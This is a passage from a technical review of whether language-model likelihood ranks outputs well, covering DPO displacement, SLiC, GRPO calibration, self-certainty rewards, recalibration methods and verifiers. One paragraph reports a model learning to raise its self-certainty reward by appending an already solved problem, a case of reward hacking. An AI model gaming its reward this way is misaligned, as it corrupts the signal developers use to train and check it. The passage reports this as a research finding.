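A language model uses a vector for each token to compute that token's probability. Training on a preferred and a rejected token pushes the model's internal state towards the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Razin and colleagues prove that the log-probability of any third token rises faster the better its vector aligns with that difference.

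An invented example with two numbers per vector shows how this can favour the opposite answer. The first number stands for meaning (negative for "no") and the second for plainness of style. If "No" is (−1, 1) and "Never" is (−1.2, −0.2), subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0.2, 1.2), which is mostly style because the shared negative meaning mostly cancels. "Yes", at (1, 1), has an inner product of 1.4 with this difference, while "Nope", at (−1, 0.5), has only 0.4. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" therefore raises "Yes" faster than "Nope".

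For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal representations of the two answers in each pair. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs, with similarity varying from group to group. The more similar the paired answers were, the more likelihood the preferred answers lost. With the least similar pairs, the preferred answers gained likelihood. The number of edits separating the two answers did not predict the effect.

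Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the requests, both answers in the pair were refusals, so the model learned to prefer one refusal to another while probability shifted from refusals to compliant answers. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but raised the refusal rate less.

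Displacement is probably often harmless, since DPO improves general instruction-following in many models. It may be more of a problem in sequence design, where the preferred and rejected sequences are both close variants of the same input. Displacement could explain why the DPO model in the case study generated a growing share of infeasible sequences, but nobody has tested this.

### SLiC: training the likelihoods to follow quality

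Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), the method that Zhao, Khalman and colleagues proposed in 2022, trains the order directly. A fine-tuned model generates several candidates for each prompt in its training data. The system scores each candidate by its similarity to the reference answer, using the model's own internal representations of the two texts. It then draws pairs of candidates and continues training with a loss such as

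$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \max\bigl(0,\; \beta - \log p(y_+ \mid x) + \log p(y_- \mid x)\bigr)$$

where $y_+$ is the candidate with the higher score and β is the required lead in log-likelihood. If β is 1 and the better candidate has a log-likelihood of −12 against −11.5 for the worse one, the loss is 1.5. It reaches zero once the better candidate leads by 1, which makes it about 2.7 times as likely. A variant called the margin loss replaces β with β times the difference in score, so that a much better candidate needs a larger lead.

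Unlike the DPO loss, this loss contains no reference model, so a loss of zero means that the model ranks the outputs in the right order. It also compares the model's own candidates, which are the outputs a user later has to choose among. But it depends only on the difference between two likelihoods, so both could fall together, and the analysis by Razin and colleagues covers losses of this form. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues add a second term that keeps the model close to its fine-tuned version, but about 85% of the improvement remained without that term.

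The main tests of SLiC used four summarisation data sets and a 500-million-parameter model, and measured quality by word overlap with the reference summaries. The rank loss improved the score by 4.3% over fine-tuning alone, and the margin loss by 3.6%. The SLiC paper concludes that the candidates' order matters more than the exact differences in their scores, but the gap of 0.7 percentage points between the two losses is modest support for that.

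SLiC also removed most of the need for length normalisation. The next table gives average quality relative to the fine-tuned model with normalisation.

| Model | Without length normalisation | With length normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | −5.15% | 0 |
| After SLiC | +3.31% | +3.42% |

Length normalisation added about 5 points before SLiC training and 0.1 points after it. Training on correctly ordered candidates appears to have removed one of the errors in the original ranking, the bias against long outputs.

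SLiC's effect on larger candidate pools matters more for ranking. The fine-tuned model's output got worse beyond an optimal number of candidates, as in the translation experiments with large beams. After SLiC, quality kept rising up to the 20 candidates tested, though only slightly beyond 10, so the most likely candidate was no longer a bad choice.

This is the clearest evidence that training can correct how a model ranks different outputs for the same prompt, but it comes from short texts and models of at most 2 billion parameters. Each model was tested on new examples from the data set it had trained on, so it is unclear how well the corrected ranking holds for prompts unlike those in that data set. The method also needs a reference answer, or some other way to score outputs, for every training prompt.

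### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

For mathematics and code, an automatic check can supply the score. The usual algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training raises the probability of answers with positive values and lowers the probability of those with negative values.

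Training with this reward raises correct answers relative to wrong ones for the same prompt, but only if the group of sampled answers contains both. If all eight answers are wrong, every value is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward signal. A wrong answer with high likelihood can therefore stay ranked above correct ones on questions the model almost always gets wrong. The reward also does not distinguish a good correct solution from a clumsy one.

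The objective in such training allows a model to put all its probability on a single correct output, but doesn't require it. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that overconfidence is inevitable because this is the best solution, but the paper's own proof shows that any way of spreading the probability over correct outputs is equally good.

Average confidence did rise in their experiments, from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They trained Qwen3-8B, with its thinking phase off, on maths problems and tested it on competition problems. They define confidence as the product of all token probabilities, but a 500-token solution would need an average token probability of 0.9997 to score 0.88. The values look more like per-token averages.

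Across five maths benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. The expected calibration error fell from 0.311 to 0.248, mainly because more answers were right. A measure restricted to bins where confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362. (It can exceed the full error only if it averages over the overconfident bins alone.)

Overconfidence need not disturb the ranking, however. The AUROC, here computed from the model's token probabilities, shows what happened to the order:

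| Benchmark | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.743 | 0.726 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.750 | 0.736 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.796 | 0.742 |
| AMC 2023 | 0.832 | 0.850 |
| AMC 2024 | 0.759 | 0.693 |
| Average | 0.776 | 0.749 |

The published average before training is 0.796, but the five values average 0.776. The ranking got slightly worse on four of the five benchmarks. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so the individual changes are uncertain. On three coding benchmarks, AUROC rose after GRPO, in one case from 0.659 to 0.788. The table with these coding results does not separate token probabilities from stated confidence. The maths average for the confidence that the model states in words fell from 0.609 to 0.532, which is close to chance.

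Likelihood therefore kept most of its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, even though its absolute values became much less informative. These AUROC values pool answers to different problems, so they mainly measure how well likelihood separates easy problems from hard ones. C²GSPG, a variant of GRPO that uses token-based confidence during training, reached an average AUROC of 0.815, but its accuracy was lower, at 57.6% compared with 60.4%.

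*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, an Amazon study by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, compares GRPO with SFT and also tests both on unfamiliar data. It measures confidence as the probability of the final decision token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer, and leaves out the reasoning before it. The researchers trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 500 examples per task. The table averages the results over the three sizes.

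| Test set | Accuracy: SFT | Accuracy: GRPO | ECE: untuned | ECE: SFT | ECE: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (trained on) | 76.3% | 79.8% | 22.6% | 7.4% | 18.7% |
| OpenBookQA (new) | 86.9% | 91.1% | 12.3% | 4.6% | 7.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation (trained on) | 86.5% | 88.5% | 19.3% | 4.2% | 11.3% |
| XSTest (new) | 83.0% | 84.6% | 18.9% | 9.0% | 15.3% |

GRPO gave higher accuracy than SFT but worse calibration, including on the two data sets that the models had not trained on. After GRPO, the calibration error on CommonsenseQA was close to the 20.2% of questions that the models got wrong, as expected when nearly every confidence is close to 1.

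The SFT and GRPO models differed in more than their training objective, since the GRPO models reasoned before giving a decision and the SFT models did not. Yaldiz and colleagues found that reasoning alone produces extreme confidence. They drew 64 samples per question from the untuned models, and the decision token had a probability above 0.99 in 95 to nearly 100% of them. When they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different decision, the model switched its decision in 92 to 100% of cases, again with confidence close to 1.

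When a model writes out its reasoning before deciding, the decision token's probability mostly reflects how well the decision follows from that reasoning. Two outputs that reach opposite conclusions can both get 0.99, so this probability is a poor way to choose between them. The likelihoods of the whole outputs, including the reasoning, might still differ. Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't measure whether they do, or whether small differences between decision-token probabilities above 0.99 still rank questions correctly.

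Users of commercial models have little information about these effects. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

### Rewarding the model's own confidence

If a model's confident answers tend to be correct, training it on its own confidence might improve it without an answer key. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, tried this with Intuitor, a version of GRPO that replaces the correctness reward with self-certainty, the score that Kang and colleagues had proposed for best-of-N. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with Intuitor and, separately, with ordinary GRPO, using the same 7,500 maths problems.

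| Benchmark | Before training | Correctness reward | Self-certainty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| MATH500 | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |

The gains came within the first ten training steps. At that point, the self-certainty version scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500, ahead of the version with the correctness reward at the same step. Both scores were slightly higher than the self-certainty version's final scores, so the remaining training did not improve its results in mathematics.

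Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, got much less favourable results from a similar experiment. They trained Qwen models with three rewards, including length-normalised log-likelihood. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then fell, eventually below its starting level. Some runs collapsed, with answers suddenly becoming shorter.

Most of the early gain came from following instructions better, such as giving the answer in the required format, and little from better reasoning. This explains why base models benefited while instruction-tuned models improved little or got worse. As training went on, the models used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a check or a change of approach. Qwen2.5-Math, a base model specialised in mathematics, was an exception and kept improving throughout training.

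Zhang and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that all three rewards concentrate the model's probability on fewer outputs. An invented example shows how this alone can produce a rise and then a fall. On 60% of questions, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1. On the other 40%, the right answer has 0.4 and a wrong one 0.6. Raising the probabilities to a power α and rescaling them imitates the effect of training:

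| α | Accuracy | Top answer's probability, first group | Top answer's probability, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before training) | 70.0% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 72.0% | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 71.6% | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 66.6% | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 60.7% | 1.00 | 0.98 |

At first, accuracy rises because the model loses its occasional mistakes on questions where its likeliest answer is right faster than its occasional successes on questions where its likeliest answer is wrong. Once no mistakes remain in the first group, the model only loses successes, and accuracy falls. The difference between the two groups' top probabilities also shrinks from 0.30 to 0.02, so likelihood no longer separates the questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. Accuracy would keep rising if the right answer were the likeliest on nearly every question, which may be why a model already strong in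 mathematics was the exception.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues did not see this loss of separation. After training on self-certainty, the scores of right and wrong answers on MATH500 differed more clearly than after training on correctness. However, they compared answers to different problems, and because they stopped training before any collapse, their result does not show that the separation would last.

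Training did collapse under other conditions. When a fixed copy of the original model supplied the self-certainty score, the model in training learned to raise its score by appending a second, already solved problem to its answer. Around step 100, the answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. Rewarding log-likelihood under a fixed copy similarly led to repetitive text. Updating the scorer along with the model prevented it from learning to append solved problems. Using self-certainty directly as the loss, without comparing answers within a group, also led to collapse.

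Majority voting can supply the reward instead, by treating the model's most common answer as the correct one. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), this again improved accuracy before a rapid decline. The share of majority answers that were correct was already falling before the decline, as each round of training reinforced earlier mistakes. Leaving out the questions with a wrong majority answer, which is only possible with an answer key, kept training stable. This is good evidence that the wrong answers caused the decline.

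Other work changes which tokens or models the reward depends on. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) points out that a model can win more votes by making a common answer more probable, without reasoning better. Its method excludes the answer tokens from the update, so that only the reasoning changes, and performs about as well as training with true answers. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) replaces average self-certainty with comparisons between answers at several levels of certainty, and uses this signal selectively. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) attributes the instability to excessive rewards for confident mistakes and combines the judgements of several models, which reduces the influence of any one model's confidence on its own reward. This improved on the best method based on a single model's confidence by 6.2% and came within 3.6% of training with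 checked answers.

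## Correcting the score or replacing it

Someone who can't retrain a model can still adjust its likelihoods or rank the candidates by something else. Most adjustments change only the scale, which can turn a likelihood into a realistic forecast of accuracy. But the same candidate still ranks first, so these adjustments can't improve the choice among several answers.

### Corrections that keep the order

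A function that always rises keeps every pair of candidates in the same order. A common example is Platt scaling, which fits two constants, a and b, to outputs that the oracle has marked right or wrong. It then converts a score s into the confidence

$$\sigma(as + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as+b)}}$$

If a is positive, the candidate with the highest score also gets the highest confidence. If likelier outputs are usually worse, the fitted a will be negative, which reverses the ranking.

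Isotonic regression fits a curve of predicted quality that never falls as the score rises. A strictly rising fit preserves the candidates' order, but the usual fit is a step function, so candidates on the same step tie. In the earlier four-bin example, regret rose from 0.35 in the bin at 0.6 to 0.50 in the top bin. Higher regret means lower quality, so an isotonic fit can't represent that rise and gives both bins a regret of 0.425.

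Temperature scaling on multiple-choice questions divides the log-probabilities of the options by one number, τ, and rescales the resulting probabilities to sum to 1. This keeps the options for each question in order, so the chosen answers stay the same, but it can change how the questions rank by the probability of their top option. Suppose the options have probabilities of 0.50, 0.49, 0.005 and 0.005 on one question, and 0.45, 0.183, 0.183 and 0.183 on another. At τ = 0.5, the top options get 0.51 and 0.67, so the second question now ranks above the first.

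### Why temperature can reorder whole sequences

Changing the temperature at every token is different, because the rescaling happens separately at each step. The new log-likelihood of an output is

$$\log p_\tau(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\tau}\log p(y \mid x) \;-\; \sum_{t}\log \sum_{v} p(v \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\tau}$$

where v runs over the vocabulary. The first term alone would preserve the order. The second depends on how widely the model spread its probability at each step of that particular output, so it differs between candidates.

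A temperature above 1 penalises outputs that pass through steps with many alternatives, and one below 1 favours them. This is why halving the temperature put the output beginning with A ahead in the earlier example with first tokens A and B. Either change could improve or worsen a ranking. Researchers usually fit τ by minimising cross-entropy on labelled examples, which doesn't optimise the order of whole outputs, so any reordering needs to be tested separately.

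### Histogram binning

Histogram binning replaces each likelihood with the average quality the oracle measured in its bin. Unlike corrections that always increase with likelihood, it can fix the ranking when quality drops at the highest likelihoods. In the four-bin example, it ranks the bin at 0.6 first, which lowers the expected regret of a top-ranked output from 0.50 to 0.35.

Estimating the average regret in each bin requires oracle calls. If regret within a bin has a standard deviation of 0.3, each bin needs about 32 scored outputs for the difference between averages of 0.35 and 0.50 to be twice its standard error. The most likely 1% of outputs needs its own scored examples, because its average would otherwise be a guess. Finding 32 of them by scoring outputs at random would take about 3,200 calls, but generating 3,200 outputs, sorting them by likelihood and scoring the top 32 takes only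 32 calls.

Binning can also correct the wrong relationship between likelihood and quality. To choose among answers to one prompt, the bins should use each candidate's log-likelihood minus the average for its prompt, or they will correct only the order across prompts. In the sequence-design study, binning with reward as the measure of quality would lower the ranking of outputs with likelihoods above 0.7, even though those outputs had the lowest regret.

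### Whether a correction survives a shift

In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) recalibrate confidence without an answer key. They draw two responses to each of several hundred questions and record whether the final answers agree. Each comparison is very noisy, so they fit an isotonic regression to all of them to estimate how often answers at each confidence level agree with a second attempt. Once the regression is fitted, the method needs only one response per question.

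They applied this to the length-normalised likelihood, which they call token probability, and to a new score that a small model learned to predict from the reasoning model's internal state at the end of its response. Over 36 combinations of model and dataset, recalibration cut the calibration error of token probabilities from 0.197 to 0.069. Their AUROC went from 0.655 to 0.647, since a curve that never falls can affect AUROC only by creating ties. The learned score separated right answers from wrong ones better, reaching an AUROC of 0.708 when it trained on five responses per question.

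Zollo and colleagues then fitted the corrections on one kind of question and tested them on another. Some tests changed the language, using maths problems in eight languages and, for example, fitting on Romance languages and testing on the rest. Others switched between two maths datasets or among three question-answering datasets. The table gives the expected calibration error.

| Confidence score | New languages | New maths dataset | New question-answering dataset |
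|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probabilities | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Recalibrated token probabilities | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Learned score, recalibrated | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

Recalibration still helped in new languages, but it made token probabilities worse on a new maths dataset. Zollo and colleagues infer that the relation between token probability and agreement changes from one dataset to another. The learned score worked better on new data, although in maths it was barely better than raw probabilities. Because its target is the model's agreement with itself, it can also be high when the model is consistently wrong.

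Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, found the same fragility in temperature scaling. They tested four chat models on multiple-choice questions, first with a temperature fitted on matching questions and then with one fitted on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. They compared temperature scaling with their own method, CALM, which retrains the model with an adjustable temperature and offset for every token in the vocabulary. The training favours less concentrated predictions, as long as the model still does well on its training task.

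| Model | Uncorrected error | Temperature from matching questions | Temperature from Alpaca | CALM trained on Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.088 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.082 |

The temperature fitted on Alpaca made calibration worse for two models and better for two. CALM improved calibration for all four, but retraining can change a model's answers as well as its confidence, and Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. CALM's results for Llama and Mistral also varied noticeably between training runs. Plain temperature scaling fitted on matching questions beat CALM on every model. A modest set of labelled examples from the target task therefore seems more useful than a sophisticated correction learned from a different task.

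### Asking the model to judge its answers

A model can also evaluate an answer after writing it. In *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) drew four answers per question from Google's PaLM 2 and removed duplicates. In one method, they showed the model each answer with a yes-or-no question about whether it was factual, informative, unbiased and safe, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. In another, they listed the answers as options A to D and used the probability of each letter as that answer's score.

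They tested both on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions and on summaries of Reddit posts. The accuracy columns show how often the chosen candidate was good, which tests ranking within a prompt. The AUROC column shows how well the score separated good chosen answers from bad ones across questions.

| Score | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA AUROC | Summary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
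| Sequence likelihood | 48.2% | 0.40 | 65.8% |
| Length-normalised likelihood | 52.8% | 0.50 | 69.4% |
| Letter of the option | 58.3% | 0.53 | 70.2% |
| Probability of "yes" | 59.1% | 0.74 | 68.7% |

On TruthfulQA, both kinds of self-evaluation chose better answers than likelihood did, but only the yes-or-no version also showed which questions the model had got right. Ren and colleagues give two reasons why the probabilities of option letters compare poorly across questions. Correct options split the probability when there is more than one, and the model has to pick an option even when all of them are wrong. Adding a "None of the above" option, and treating a low probability for it as high confidence, raised the AUROC to 0.73.

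TruthfulQA is a favourable test for the yes-or-no score, because popular falsehoods are wrong answers that get a high likelihood. On the summaries, the score did no better than length-normalised likelihood. With the older GPT-3, it barely improved accuracy on TruthfulQA (67.8% against 67.2%), and its AUROC of 0.48 was no better than chance. Judging the answers adds about as much inference time as generating them, or twice as much when the two methods are combined.

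Training can improve a model's judgement of its own answers. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained models to state one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. The first is trained to predict the share of attempts at the prompt that succeed. That share is the same for every attempt, so it can identify hard prompts but cannot rank the answers to one prompt. The second is trained to predict whether the particular answer is right.

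When Finlay and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model stated its confidence only before reasoning, it had a calibration error of 0.023 on maths problems but an AUROC of only 0.508. When it stated its confidence both before and after reasoning, the error was 0.022 and the second confidence had an AUROC of 0.797. On three unfamiliar question sets, the 7-billion-parameter model raised its confidence by an average of 5.0 percentage points while reasoning towards right answers and lowered it by 3.6 points for wrong ones. This suggests that the second confidence contains some information about the individual answer, although the change may partly reflect how hard the question is. Finlay and colleagues did not test the method as a way to choose among answers. Calibration still failed on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, where the larger model answered about 5% correctly and had a calibration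 error of 0.399. The method also requires reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

### A separate verifier

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* uses a verifier, a second model that scores the first one's answers. The verifier works backward, measuring the per-token likelihood of the written reasoning given the question and the proposed answer. Training raises this likelihood for reasoning that led to right answers and requires it to exceed the likelihood of reasoning that led to wrong ones by a margin.

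On the Countdown arithmetic puzzle, this verifier picked a right answer 96.9% of the time, compared with about 75% for both likelihood and majority voting from 32 attempts. When it instead accepted the first answer that scored above a threshold, it reached 96.2% with about four attempts per problem.

The verifier's gain was much smaller on GSM8K, where it scored 76.5%, compared with 75.4% for voting and 63.1% for likelihood. When right answers were in the minority, it picked one 38.3% of the time, about twice as often as voting. But when they were in the majority, it scored 92.7%, compared with 99.7% for voting. A Countdown answer is a whole expression, which shows much more of the solution than the single number that answers a GSM8K problem. The verifier worked better on Countdown, but users need it less there because they can check an expression by evaluating it.

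Scoring a candidate takes one pass through the verifier, without generating any text. Training the verifier required 32 attempts per problem, an answer key and a long fine-tuning run. The test problems were of the same kind as the training problems, so its accuracy on other kinds is unknown. A verifier may also overrate unfamiliar outputs, as likelihood can, and best-of-N would then select them.

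### Random oracle calls

Using part of the oracle budget to test random rejected candidates shows what the ranking is discarding. Suppose the system that Chen and colleagues built had used 200 of its 2,000 calls per round this way, and none of those candidates beat the best sequence so far. With 95% confidence, at most 1.5% of the rejected candidates would then be better than that sequence, which would be good evidence that the filter isn't discarding improvements on a large scale. But a round can reject about 120,000 candidates, so the test could miss up to about 1,800 better sequences, and random calls are a poor way to find such rare successes.

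The 200 calls used on rejected candidates cannot be used on more promising ones. Their results give an unbiased estimate of how rejected candidates score, provided they are kept separate from the results for selected candidates. Training the model on these results also adds low-likelihood examples that its training data would otherwise lack. No published test in sequence design shows what share of the budget is best to use this way. When nearly every rejected candidate is infeasible, most of these calls will produce no measurement.

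### Limits on distance

A designer can also reject candidates that are too far from any example with a known score. Chen and colleagues point out that learned approximations of biological measurements are reliable only near their data, and that unrestricted optimisation tends to find false optima. When their model changed ten or more symbols, the results were mostly infeasible. A limit of eight changes, the most in any of its training pairs, would have removed these edits without any oracle calls.

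LaMBO-2, the specialised system in the comparison, lets the user set the number of positions to change and a maximum edit distance. It produced the most varied designs and the largest share of feasible ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of limiting edits, because the two systems also differ in architecture and training, and LaMBO-2 needed separate tuning for each problem.

The limit should apply to the distance from the nearest scored sequence. Limiting each refinement step isn't enough, since ten steps of up to eight changes each could replace an entire 32-symbol sequence. After each round of oracle scoring, the permitted region can expand to include sequences near the newly scored ones.

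A distance limit doesn't exclude near-copies of the input, but it does exclude any excellent candidate far away. Distance also predicts error imperfectly. In the GB1 protein scans, likelihood tracked fitness better among variants with more changes. For text, edit counts are of little use because one word can reverse the meaning. Distance in a model's internal representations predicted quality in earlier work on summaries and translations, but Ren and colleagues consider this method difficult to apply to large language models because their training data are too broad to describe in that way.

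### Deciding whether to rank by likelihood

The following test needs an oracle for a limited number of candidates.

1. Decide whether likelihood has to choose among answers to one prompt or identify the prompts that the model is likely to get wrong. Success at one doesn't count as evidence for the other.
2. Fix the model, the sampling settings, the length normalisation and the number of candidates, N. Take at least 100 prompts from the intended task. Results from elsewhere are no substitute, because Zenn and Geiping found that the link between likelihood and correctness could change sign between datasets and models, even within one decoding method.
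3. To test the choice among answers, have the oracle score all N candidates for each prompt, and compare the likeliest candidate with the average of its pool. If that is too expensive, score the likeliest and one random candidate. With right-or-wrong answers and 100 prompts, the standard error is up to 5 percentage points even with full scoring, so a gain of less than about 10 points may be chance.
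4. Compare the result with cheap alternatives, such as a single low-temperature sample, the shortest answer or a majority vote. Use likelihood only if it beats them.
5. Repeat the comparison with smaller pools drawn from the same scored candidates. If quality peaks before N, generate fewer candidates, or use histogram binning if there are enough scores from the top of the range.
6. To identify risky prompts, check the AUROC and both ends of the calibration curve. If the order is good but the confidence values are wrong, recalibrate them on prompts from the same task.
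7. Once the ranking is in use, keep sending a few random candidates to the oracle. Repeat the test when the model, the sampling settings or the kind of prompt changes, or when the selected candidates stop outperforming the random ones.
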